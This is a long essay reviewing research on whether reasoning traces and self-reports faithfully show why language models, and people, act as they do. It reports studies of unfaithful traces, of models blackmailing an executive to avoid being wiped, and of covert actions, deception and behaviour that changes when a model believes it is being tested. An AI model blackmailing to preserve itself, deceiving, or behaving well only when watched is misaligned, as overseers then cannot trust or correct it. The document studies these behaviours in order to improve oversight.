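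Looking inside the network can sometimes show whether the reasoning or the answer came first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. As Barez and colleagues recount, the trace calculated a cosine as 0.8 and used it to reach 4. Lindsey and colleagues identified which internal features contributed to each step and found that the model had worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8. The trace therefore contained a step invented to fit the hint, which is worse than leaving the hint unmentioned.

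### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace should not count as an explanation of a model's answer without further checks. They set out four conditions a faithful trace must meet. The table applies these conditions to an agent that writes "B has the best delivery record, so order from B."

| Condition | What it requires | How the agent's trace could fail |
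|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Reversing a step would change the conclusion | The agent would order from B even if the trace said its record was the worst |
| Causal dependence | The conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else | The manager's note decided the order |
| Completeness | The trace includes every critical cause | Delivery mattered, but so did B's place at the top of the list |
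| Soundness | The reasoning meets proper standards, such as logic | The delivery records don't support the claim about B |

Barez and colleagues call these conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second claim seems right. If an agent orders from B because it misread the delivery records, a trace that repeats the mistake is an accurate record of what happened.

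Causal relevance and causal dependence also require more than accuracy. They mainly concern whether the words govern the answer, while completeness concerns whether the words reveal its causes. The two causal conditions therefore rule out a true stated reason that shares a cause with the act but does not influence it. If Nadia would have taken the hospital job even if she had said nothing, her sentence about meaningful work would count as unfaithful, although it would mislead nobody.

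The timing of a trace doesn't show whether it reports what moved the model. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a trace comes before the answer but need not cause it, and that reasoning produced after the conclusion was fixed can still be faithful.

Barez and colleagues compare unfaithful traces with human confabulation. They cite Nisbett and Wilson's participants and the split-brain patients as "conceptually similar" cases, but deny that language models think like people. They suggest that in both people and models, many processes run in parallel while the stated explanation is a single tidy story. They call the link with split-brain patients speculative, which is fair given how few patients there are. They leave out the people who reported fairly accurately how much size or traffic had mattered in choosing a home.

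The human comparison creates a problem for their argument. If people often misreport their reasons too, why demand more of models? Barez and colleagues give three reasons:

- Important human decisions leave other evidence, such as official documents, while people often rely on traces without any such check.
- People don't normally undergo training that separates their thoughts from their words, but developers can train a model, even by accident, to keep an aim out of its trace.
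- Nobody may inspect a person's thoughts at will, but researchers may inspect a network.

Their survey of 1,000 papers on reasoning traces gives the first reason some support. GPT-4o classified 21.7% of the papers as relying on traces to reveal how a model works, including 14 of the 35 on medicine. One objection to the second reason is that a company could keep records of an agent's decisions, just as a hospital does for its doctors. The third reason seems the most persuasive. It would justify a stricter standard even if models reported their reasons as accurately as people do, because with models we have a way to check.

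### Is leaving out a cause the same as misreporting it?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace will leave out some causes of the model's answer, because a network does many calculations at once and the trace has to compress them into a sequence of words. They say the hint test measures whether the model reports one known influence, the hint. A trace could pass by mentioning a hint that made no difference, or fail despite describing the rest of the reasoning accurately.

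To test this, they had models answer each question 128 times and asked how likely it was that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the hint. If $n$ of the answers switched to the hinted option, and $c$ of those traces mentioned the hint, the chance is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b but below 50% for the other two small models. When the hint was metadata or black squares, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance for the small models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many traces that leave out the professor are incomplete rather than false.

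This conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. Suppose all 128 answers switch and 16 of the traces mention the hint. A single trace has a 12.5% chance of mentioning it, but a sample of 16 traces has about a 90% chance of including at least one that does. Someone overseeing an agent usually sees only the trace that came with the order, so the 12.5% matters more to them. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure can't show whether the hint shaped the reasoning in every attempt or the model occasionally wrote a faithful trace. But it shows that a model can often state an influence even when a particular trace leaves it out, so sampling several traces could help an overseer.

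They also measured whether a hint can affect the answer through a trace that never mentions it. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 without the hint. If we add the hint but keep the original trace, the probability rises to 0.35, so the hint's direct effect is 0.25. If we remove the hint but insert the trace the model wrote after seeing it, the probability is 0.40, so the effect through the trace is 0.30.

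The effect of the professor's opinion through the trace was above zero in all three small models on every task. Metadata mostly affected the answer directly, while the black squares mostly affected it through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that such traces are not just justifications added afterwards.

That seems correct, but it doesn't make the traces good evidence of what moved the model. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write arguments for C, and those arguments then lead it to answer C. The trace affects the answer but omits the opinion's influence, so a reader would think the facts alone had persuaded the model. Evidence that a trace affects the answer therefore cannot show that it discloses what influenced the model.

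Even a trace that mentions the hint may not reveal the model's goal. "A professor recommends C, so I'll choose C" could come from a model that aims to be right and trusts experts, or from one that aims to agree with whoever is in the prompt. Telling them apart would take further tests, such as giving the model a hint from an expert whom the user openly dislikes.

In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a more practical defence, arguing that traces may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful". Barez and colleagues cite the post for two claims, one of which is that a reasonable explanation of a correct answer can be useful even if the model reached the answer another way. Their example is a model that copies a diagnosis from a similar case but explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the explanation, though it would hide any mistake that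 came from copying.

The other claim is that, on hard tasks, the model needs the trace to reach its answer. This limits what the hint tests show, because a model can copy "the answer is C" without working anything out. A hint in a code that took too many dependent steps to break in one pass would be harder to use without leaving a sign in the trace. Barez and colleagues accept that traces may help produce the answer on such tasks, and suggest testing faithfulness task by task, since a model might use its trace to work out the answer in some cases but not others.

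### Explanations that come after the answer

People often confuse evidence about reasoning traces with evidence about the explanations models give when asked about an earlier answer. Lindsey and colleagues' best-known example, which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, is of the second kind. According to Barez and colleagues, some internal features worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", while others calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

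This is a retrospective report, although Barez and colleagues present it as an unfaithful trace. The model could add the numbers without writing anything down, so there may have been no working to remember. Its explanation resembles both the plausible reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave and Gemini's claim to have read its elephant poem aloud.

Models may find it especially hard to explain a skill they have learned to perform without writing a reasoning trace. Researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do several tasks without a trace, then asked them to state the rules. The models got better at chess puzzles and at a made-up board game, but not at explaining their moves, and they often invented rules. On a table-lookup task, a model often said correctly that it had to add two numbers. However, it had guessed the same rule about as often before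 training, so the correct answer was no evidence that it could observe what it had learned. Nisbett and Wilson wanted this kind of control in studies of people. The narrow training also damaged the models' ability to discuss chess at all, so they may have failed partly because they had lost the ability to explain a skill, and not only because they could not observe it.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked the simpler question of whether a model can tell that someone has altered its internal activity. Eight open models could not. Across more than 11,000 paired trials, they scored 0.5007 at telling altered runs from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activity did contain evidence of the alterations, because a simple program reading it detected them with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. After training on this task, a model could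 report the alterations almost perfectly.

So a network can contain information that doesn't show up in its answers. Ferrara tested models no larger than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and an artificial alteration is not the same as a reason for acting. But the result suggests that inspecting a model could reveal internal events that the model fails to report when asked.

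Self-reports from larger commercial models can also be unreliable. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task and had them rate their own distress from 1 to 7 with every action. One tool was described as resetting the model's "processing state" but changed nothing about the task. Its description was enough to make the models lower their ratings by 1.17 points on average after using it, far more than after using a neutral tool.

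Szeider notes that the description might have changed some internal state, which the models then reported accurately. Either way, the ratings did not track progress on the task. The models were reporting a state rather than reasons, but an agent's account of why it ordered from B might also shift with the wording of its instructions.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues, is the closest match to the human research on rental homes. They trained language models to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, then asked the models how much each attribute had counted. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, repeated the design with open Qwen3 models.

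Each of their 100 characters chose between options with five attributes. For example, Gregor Samsa might choose between washing machines by noise, price and three other features. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight $p_i$ from −100 to 100, and the value of an option was

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$, and $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible scores. If noise runs from 40 to 80 decibels and has a weight of −80, a machine at 70 decibels gets −80 × 0.75 = −60 for noise. The training data included only which option each character preferred, not the weights. Because the weights were random, the model could not work them out from common sense.

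The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well before it could report accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights that best fitted its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' true weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had no training in reporting. It gave its reports in separate conversations, so it could not infer the weights by looking back at its choices. The smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not recover in this way.

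The model's correlation of 0.83 is close to the averages of 0.80 and 0.86 for people choosing homes, and both studies compare reported weights with weights fitted to choices. But this similarity does not show that the model has as much insight into its choices as people do. The people had just made 100 choices of their own, whereas the model had learned strangers' preferences through thousands of training steps. Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 reports for each character, but each person reported only once. The model's preferences were also designed as weighted sums, whereas only 40% of people chose that way.

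The range of weights also makes the two scores harder to compare. The model's weights could be negative, so its score depended partly on whether it correctly reported that an attribute counted for or against an option. A report that got every sign right but gave all the weights the same size would have a correlation of about 0.88 when pooled over many characters. People had to say how much they had cared about each attribute, which is a different and probably harder test.

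Morris and colleagues had also compared choosers with observers. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with models in *Me, Myself, and π*. They asked models to predict, without writing a trace, features of their own behaviour, such as a particular word in their answer or their choice in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it.

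This favours the view that models have some knowledge that outsiders lack, but a model can predict its own choices without observing its internal workings. When asked what it would choose in a dilemma, it can make the choice and report the result. Naphade and colleagues allowed for this by comparing GPT-5.2's predictions with its immediate answers. The predictions were closer than the immediate answers to what it chose after reasoning in full. Even so, predicting a choice correctly doesn't show that the model knows the reasons for it.

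### Does the report come from the thing it describes?

A report can be accurate by luck, or because the speaker learned the right words separately. Atkinson and colleagues therefore use "introspection" only for reports that are accurate and grounded, meaning that the process they describe produced them. To test for grounding, they looked at which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for reporting.

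They made 32 pairs of models that had learned the same new character. One model in each pair started from the model at 1,000 steps and reported badly, and the other started from the model at 3,000 steps and reported well. The parts that mattered for choosing and for reporting were more alike in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08 (1 would be a perfect match). In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate models, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

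This difference could explain the bad reports, because a preference stored around layer 49 cannot affect what happens at layer 38 in the same forward pass. A further experiment supports this explanation. A 14-billion-parameter model gave bad reports when training could change all 40 of its layers, but markedly better ones when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20, so that the preferences had to be stored in earlier layers.

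The researchers also switched on only the parts of the added training that mattered most for one task, and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same amount. This is stronger evidence than similarity alone, because it shows that the same parts help produce both the choice and the report.

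Some accurate models had low similarity, however. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these could be "correct confabulators", which give the right answer by an ungrounded route. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often arrived at correct reasons this way too, but they could test this only by comparing people's reasons with observers' guesses. Researchers can look for a shared cause directly in a network, though so far only in models with simple preferences that the researchers chose. The scores for accurate and inaccurate models also overlap, so the method can distinguish groups of models, but a manager cannot yet use it to decide whether to believe a particular agent's account of its order.

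## Does putting reasons into words change what is done?

A manager who can't tell whether an agent's explanation of its order is accurate may still want to know whether writing the explanation changed the order. Stating a reason can change what someone does even when the reason misstates their motive, as with the woman who tells herself that she runs for her health.

### How much a changed intention changes behaviour

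*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) defines an intention as a decision to act or an instruction to oneself. Psychologists usually measure intentions by asking how strongly people agree with statements such as "I intend to exercise five times a week". Across 465 studies, intentions had an average correlation of 0.42 with later behaviour.

This correlation doesn't show that the intentions caused the behaviour. Someone who has run every morning for years will say that she intends to run, and then run, whether or not the intention has any effect. In studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.22.

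Experiments are more informative. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments changed intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ), but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group, and did more of the intended behaviour than about 64%.

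Some of that 0.36 probably came from something other than intentions. Conner and Norman report that another 15 experiments in the same review barely changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. A cookery class, for example, might get people to eat more vegetables by making them better cooks, without making them more determined. But treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more. Later reviews found effects of different sizes. Eleven experiments on exercise changed intentions by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15, while 25 experiments on exercise and diet changed them by 0.64 and 0.41 respectively.

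The gap exists partly because intentions often change before people can act on them. In one study, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people with less stable ones. The gap is also wider for difficult goals. These experiments don't isolate the effect of words, because a person can become more determined without saying anything to herself.

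### If-then plans

Research on if-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions, comes closer to testing the effect of words, because people form a specific sentence. Instead of deciding to exercise more, a person might decide "If I get home from work, then I will put on my running shoes." Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that the plan strongly links a situation to a response, so that the situation itself triggers the response.

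*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found that planning when, where and how to act on a goal improved people's success by 0.65 standard deviations. Later estimates from 642 tests range from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the plan was meant to change thoughts, feelings or behaviour. Plans had larger effects when people cared a lot about the goal, rehearsed the plan, and worded it in if-then form. Wording seems to matter as well as resolve, although studies that used the if-then form may have differed in other ways.

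Plans help people carry out goals they already have, so they depend on an existing intention. The figures 0.65 and 0.36 therefore don't show that planning matters nearly twice as much as intending.

If the plan works as Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe, the words that govern an act may come long before it. A runner who made her plan on Sunday may put on her shoes on Thursday while thinking about dinner. Someone listening to her inner speech then would hear nothing about running, and might wrongly conclude that words played no part in her run.

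### Children who give themselves orders

Alexander Luria, a colleague of Vygotsky, studied how children learn to control themselves with words. In experiments in the 1950s, he asked young children to squeeze a rubber bulb when one light came on but not when another did. Many three-year-olds squeezed for both. Saying "squeeze" aloud helped them respond to the first light, but saying "don't squeeze" at the second often made them squeeze anyway. When they had to squeeze twice, saying "go, go" helped more than saying "twice", which tended to produce one long squeeze.

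Luria concluded that a child's speech at first triggers action through its rhythm and force, and that the meaning of the words controls what the child does only from around age five.

The evidence for these stages is weak. In 1970, Miller, Shelton and Flavell tested American children of similar ages, and their results did not support Luria's claims. The bulb experiments are still a useful warning that an instruction can change what someone does even when they don't follow its meaning.

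### Listing reasons for liking a jam

Putting reasons into words can also change what people want. In a 1991 study, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. The students' ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings. The correlation fell to 0.11 among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

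An expert's taste is a questionable standard for what a student should like. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem in 1993 by letting students choose a poster to take home and later measuring how satisfied they were with it. Students who had first listed their reasons were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster over an Impressionist print, and about three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

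Wilson proposed that people list whatever reasons are easy to put into words, then adopt the preference those reasons imply. For example, it may be easier to say why a picture of a cat is funny than why a Monet is beautiful. In a related 1999 study, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found that basketball fans who analysed their reasons predicted the results of games less accurately. This supports the general idea but doesn't replicate the finding about satisfaction, because the study measured the accuracy of predictions rather than how happy people were with a poster.

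The effect may also be small when the important features already have names. Morris and colleagues' home-hunters had a table that listed size and traffic, so they had less need to replace a feature they couldn't describe with one they could.

### Reasons that drift towards the choice

A choice can also change people's reasons while they are still making it. In *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* (Lee and Holyoak, 2021), 57 adults rated 100 snacks for overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition, chose between pairs of them, and rated them again. The second ratings favoured the chosen snack more than the first ratings did, on both pleasure and nutrition, and the shift was larger when the choice was difficult.

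Part of this change could be a statistical illusion. Suppose Nadia's true rating of both yoghurt and nuts is 60. Her first ratings are slightly off, at 55 for yoghurt and 65 for nuts, and she then happens to choose yoghurt. If she rates both at 60 the second time, yoghurt seems to have gained ten points on nuts, although her opinion of neither has changed.

In 2010, Chen and Risen checked for this by having some people give both sets of ratings before choosing. The ratings still moved towards the later choice, so this shift can appear even when choosing could not have caused it. But Lee and Holyoak cite several later studies that found bigger shifts when people chose after the first rating and before the second, so choosing seems to change ratings too.

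They also cite experiments on restaurants, apartments and legal disputes in which people's evaluations shifted before they reached a firm decision. This fits Swider and Steed's finding that job applicants' early favourites influenced how they interpreted later information. If Nadia leans slightly towards the hospital, she may decide that the commute isn't so bad. That makes her lean further, which makes the salary seem more reasonable. The question of whether her reasons or her choice came first may then have no clear answer.

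### Four ways to edit a trace

Researchers can interfere with a model's reasoning much more directly. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used four tests on a chat model with 175 billion parameters. Suppose the purchasing agent writes that B charges £40 and C charges £45, that both deliver on time, and that B is therefore the better choice.

- **Cutting the trace short.** Researchers stop the agent after its first sentence and ask for its order. If it already chooses B, it didn't need the rest of the trace.
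- **Inserting a mistake.** They change B's price to £50 and let the agent write the rest. If it now orders from C, the order depended on the price in the trace.
- **Paraphrasing.** Another model rewords the start of the trace, and the agent continues from there. If the agent does as well as before, it probably wasn't relying on a code hidden in the exact wording.
- **Replacing the trace with dots.** If the dots help as much as the trace did, the benefit came from extra computation and not from the words.

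The tests used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, four of which appear below. The first two columns of figures are averages over the places where the researchers cut the trace or added a mistake.

| Questions | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil-service exam | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
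| Choosing how a passage continues | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its trace for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. Paraphrasing the trace made little difference to accuracy, and dots did not improve it. On the logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so words can govern a model's answers without making them much more accurate.

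The mistake test shows that the model was using the trace if the answer changes, but it is ambiguous if the answer stays the same, because the model may have either ignored the trace or corrected the mistake.

### Words put in a model's mouth

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist used his example about Parisians speaking Italian to object to tests of this kind. He pointed out that more questions are easy for larger models, which could explain why the original tests found that these models depended less on their traces. He also doubted that edited traces could show much about ordinary ones, because the model would never have written the edited ones.

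Resampling lets researchers study a model's reasoning using only text the model wrote itself. They go back to a point in a trace, delete everything after it, and let the model continue many times. Because sampling is random, the sentences differ each time, and researchers can compare the outcomes they lead to.

Suppose the third sentence of the agent's trace is "A late delivery would cost more than the price difference." With that sentence in place, the agent orders from B in 80 of 100 continuations and from C in the other 20. The researchers then have the agent write 100 new continuations from just before that sentence. In 40 of these, the agent again writes in its third sentence that lateness is expensive, so the researchers set those aside. In the remaining 60, the agent orders from B 18 times, or 30%. The sentence therefore raises the chance of an order from B from 30% to 80%.

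The 40 similar sentences are set aside because including them could understate the effect. If their continuations also led to B 80% of the time, they would add 32 orders to the 18, giving 50 out of 100, and the effect would look like 30 percentage points instead of 50.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, introduced this filtered comparison and express the difference as one number. Let $p(a)$ be the share of continuations that end in act $a$ when the sentence stays, and $p'(a)$ the share when a different sentence replaces it. The effect is

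$$\sum_a p'(a) \ln \frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

For the agent, this is

$$0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx 0.58$$

The number is 0 when the sentence makes no difference, and it grows as the two sets of outcomes move apart.

Resampling works like a randomised experiment because all 200 continuations share the text before the sentence and differ only in the random draws. But like Bao and colleagues' corrupted steps, it can't distinguish a causal chain from a side channel. It also can't test a sentence that the model writes every time, because there are no alternatives to compare it with.

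### Plans matter more than sums

Bogdan and colleagues used this resampling method on 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, all from difficult mathematics problems. Calculations seemed to matter most when they used the older method of interrupting the model and demanding an answer, but when they resampled, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

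One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three binary digits (110) and each of the other four 6s needs four. The model first counted four for every 6, which gives 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it set out to convert the number to decimal. Its chance of reaching 19 then rose sharply, before it had done any of the arithmetic.

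Interrupting the model at that sentence did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model could not give the right answer until it had done the conversion. A calculation can be essential to an answer and still be bound to happen once the model has chosen a plan. The most useful moment for an overseer to catch may be when an agent commits to a plan.

### A reason for blackmail that made little difference

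In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to choices that have no correct answer. In their main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive called Kyle plans to wipe it at five o'clock and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair.

The traces often contain a reason, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." To test whether the model blackmailed Kyle to save itself, Macar and colleagues took 20 blackmail traces from each of four open models and resampled 100 times at each sentence.

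Deleting a sentence once isn't enough, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the trace. Sentences about survival were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four rounds of resampling. Removing them had an effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points for a model choosing evenly between two acts. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

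Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival are more like justifications added afterwards than causes. This seems right, but the aim of surviving could have had an effect without those sentences. Even with every mention of survival removed from the trace, the instructions still told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the emails still announced the wipe. Macar and colleagues accept that their result isn't definitive, because they did not look inside the models.

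They also tested nostalgebraist's objection fairly directly. They tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Some were handwritten or came from other traces, and the model itself had produced others at that point during resampling. The handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed how often the model went on to blackmail Kyle. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

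Yet 65% of the handwritten additions changed the plan in the text that immediately followed, nearly as many as the 67% of resampled ones. The two kinds differed later, when models often overwrote the sentences that didn't fit. This suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated how much traces govern models' decisions, because they relied on edits that the models could overwrite.

### Influence spread over many sentences

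Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can affect the answer through a trace that never mentions it. To see where in the trace this happens, Macar and colleagues took traces a model had written after seeing a hint, moved the first few sentences to a copy of the question without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Models that had seen a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so they may have been less likely to question their reasoning.

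They found something similar when a small model decided whether to interview job applicants. Only the name on the résumé changed, suggesting either a Black woman or a White man. Across eight prompts, the sentences in the traces statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions, though the result was statistically significant for only five prompts. Traces almost never mention race or gender in such tests. Instead, the model might say more often that one applicant was overqualified. Each sentence could be a defensible comment on the résumé, so a reader looking for a lie might not find one.

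### When the answer comes before the end of the trace

Some of a trace may come too late to affect the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find when a model settles on its answer. After each step, they read the network's internal activity as if it were about to produce its next word, and measured how much probability it gave to the correct answer. They counted a probability above 30% as commitment, then checked whether the answer had appeared in the trace yet.

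The models' internal activity and their traces agreed at only 61.9% of steps across nine open models and seven sets of problems. Agreement depended heavily on the task. It was 91% for one model on a set of logic puzzles, but only 4% for another on a planning task.

Li and colleagues then sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping types. In 58.0% of them, the model kept writing what looked like deliberation after the measure of commitment had stabilised. The researchers call these steps "confabulated", but the word describes only their timing, not a false belief about why the model chose its answer. Because the 58.0% is a share of the mismatches, it doesn't mean that more than half of all reasoning text has no effect on the answer.

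Two interventions suggest that much of this late text is only descriptive. When Li and colleagues replaced it with other text, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. Replacing other steps lowered accuracy more. When they cut traces short at one of these late steps, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut at a random step.

This is good evidence that models often keep writing after they no longer need to. But the text before that point may still have produced the answer, and a check that usually changes nothing can be worth doing for the few times it catches an error. The measure of commitment is also rough. It tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where a model settles early on a wrong one. A trace that mentioned an option in passing could also count as having reached it, because the researchers looked only for the answer's wording.

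Li and colleagues also found that traces tended to improve accuracy most where they were worst at showing when the answer was formed. The correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on the planning task. The study used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so extending the finding to today's leading models would be risky. Still, it is a reminder that a trace can be useful to a model without showing readers when the model settled on its answer.

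### Training a model to reason from written principles

If sentences in a trace can govern what a model does, developers might improve its conduct by teaching it to write better ones. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried this in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and to assume that doubtful cases break the rules.

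A covert action here means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The tests covered more than 180 situations that differed from those used in training. After training, covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models quoted the principles in their traces and applied them to new situations.

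Deception fell less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, in conversations that resembled ordinary use, where a model might, for example, claim to have fixed code when it hadn't. The two sets of figures come from different methods, so they aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI does not fully understand the difference.

One possible explanation is that the models had become better at recognising tests. Researchers examined this by changing what the traces said about being evaluated. When they removed the belief that the situation was a test, covert actions increased. When they added it, covert actions decreased. So a stated belief did affect conduct, and the training had also made that belief more common. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it. (How an audience changes stated reasons is a question for the next section.)

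Nostalgebraist's objection, that an edit may have no effect because the model notices it doesn't belong, is less of a problem here because these edits did have an effect. They may still have worked partly as new instructions, since a sentence announcing a test would probably influence a model wherever it appeared.

### Do written principles work like if-then plans?

Some of OpenAI's principles have the same form as an if-then plan. One is that if the model can't satisfy the others, it should refuse to act and raise the problem openly. With both the plan and the principle, someone settles on a response before the situation arises, so a tempting argument at the time is less likely to change it. Another principle is that no rationalization can override them.

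However, an if-then plan names a cue that is easy to recognise, such as getting home from work. A model can apply a rule against deception only if it recognises that its next action is deceptive. An agent that says "I checked all three suppliers" after checking two may treat this as a harmless summary and never apply the rule. Failing to recognise deception could also help explain the smaller improvement in ordinary conversations, though nobody has tested this.

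Another difference is that the runner's plan works because she no longer has to think about it at the door, whereas OpenAI wanted its models to reason about the principles every time. But training changes a model's weights as well as the text it writes, so the models might have become less likely to deceive whether or not they mentioned a principle.

Resampling could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could take traces in which a trained model quotes a principle and then behaves well, and resample them until the principle does not appear anywhere in the trace. If the model went back to covert actions, the written principle was governing its conduct. If it didn't, the principle would be like the runner's plan on Thursday, which can guide what she does without being in her thoughts.

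## What happens to stated reasons when someone judges them?

OpenAI's models took fewer covert actions when researchers edited their reasoning traces to say that the situation was a test. People also change what they say, and sometimes what they think, when they expect someone to judge it. Some psychologists argue that people reason mostly to justify themselves and persuade others. If they are right, this would help explain why stated reasons are an inconsistent guide to motives, since reporting motives would not be their main purpose.

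### Lawyers and press secretaries

Haidt, the psychologist behind the moral dumbfounding interviews, gave the best-known version of this view in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He argued that people usually reach a moral judgment by intuition and construct the reasoning afterwards, like a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge looking for the truth. A section of his interview with the philosopher Tamler Sommers is headed "Reason is the press secretary of the emotions".

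A press secretary has to defend decisions she didn't make, and she may not know why the president made them. Reporters who listen to her learn the arguments for a policy, which may have little to do with why the president chose it.

Haidt gave four grounds for his view. People make many judgments quickly and automatically. When they do reason, they often want a particular answer. They build justifications afterwards but feel as if they had reasoned objectively. And moral behaviour is linked more closely to emotion than to skill at moral reasoning.

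These grounds support "usually" but not "always", and Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment. He also thought reasons often affect other people. Nadia's speech about meaningful work may not have affected her own choice of job, but it could persuade her brother to apply to the hospital.

David Pizarro and Paul Bloom objected in 2003 that a fast intuition can come from earlier reasoning. Suppose a man reads about factory farming, thinks it over for months and gives up veal. Ten years later, the sight of veal disgusts him at once. If he then explains his disgust by describing how the calves live, he gives the explanation after the feeling, but he is repeating the reasoning that originally led to it.

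### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011) extended Haidt's claim from morality to reasoning in general. It proposes that the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate others' arguments. According to the introduction to Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* (2011), Haidt wanted psychology departments all over the United States to put up the paper's abstract.

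Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that people will be biased when they make a case, because an advocate looks for support for one side. They should be more demanding when they judge someone else's case, because gullible listeners are easy to exploit. Mercier and Sperber also expect reasoning to favour decisions that are easy to justify, even when they aren't better. This fits Wilson's poster study, in which students who had listed their reasons were less happy with their choice.

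In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues compared how people make and judge arguments, using a swap like the ones in the choice blindness studies. Participants solved logic problems and wrote down their reasons. They then judged what they thought were other people's answers and reasons, but one set was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when their answer had been wrong, so they weren't rejecting it only because they thought it was someone else's.

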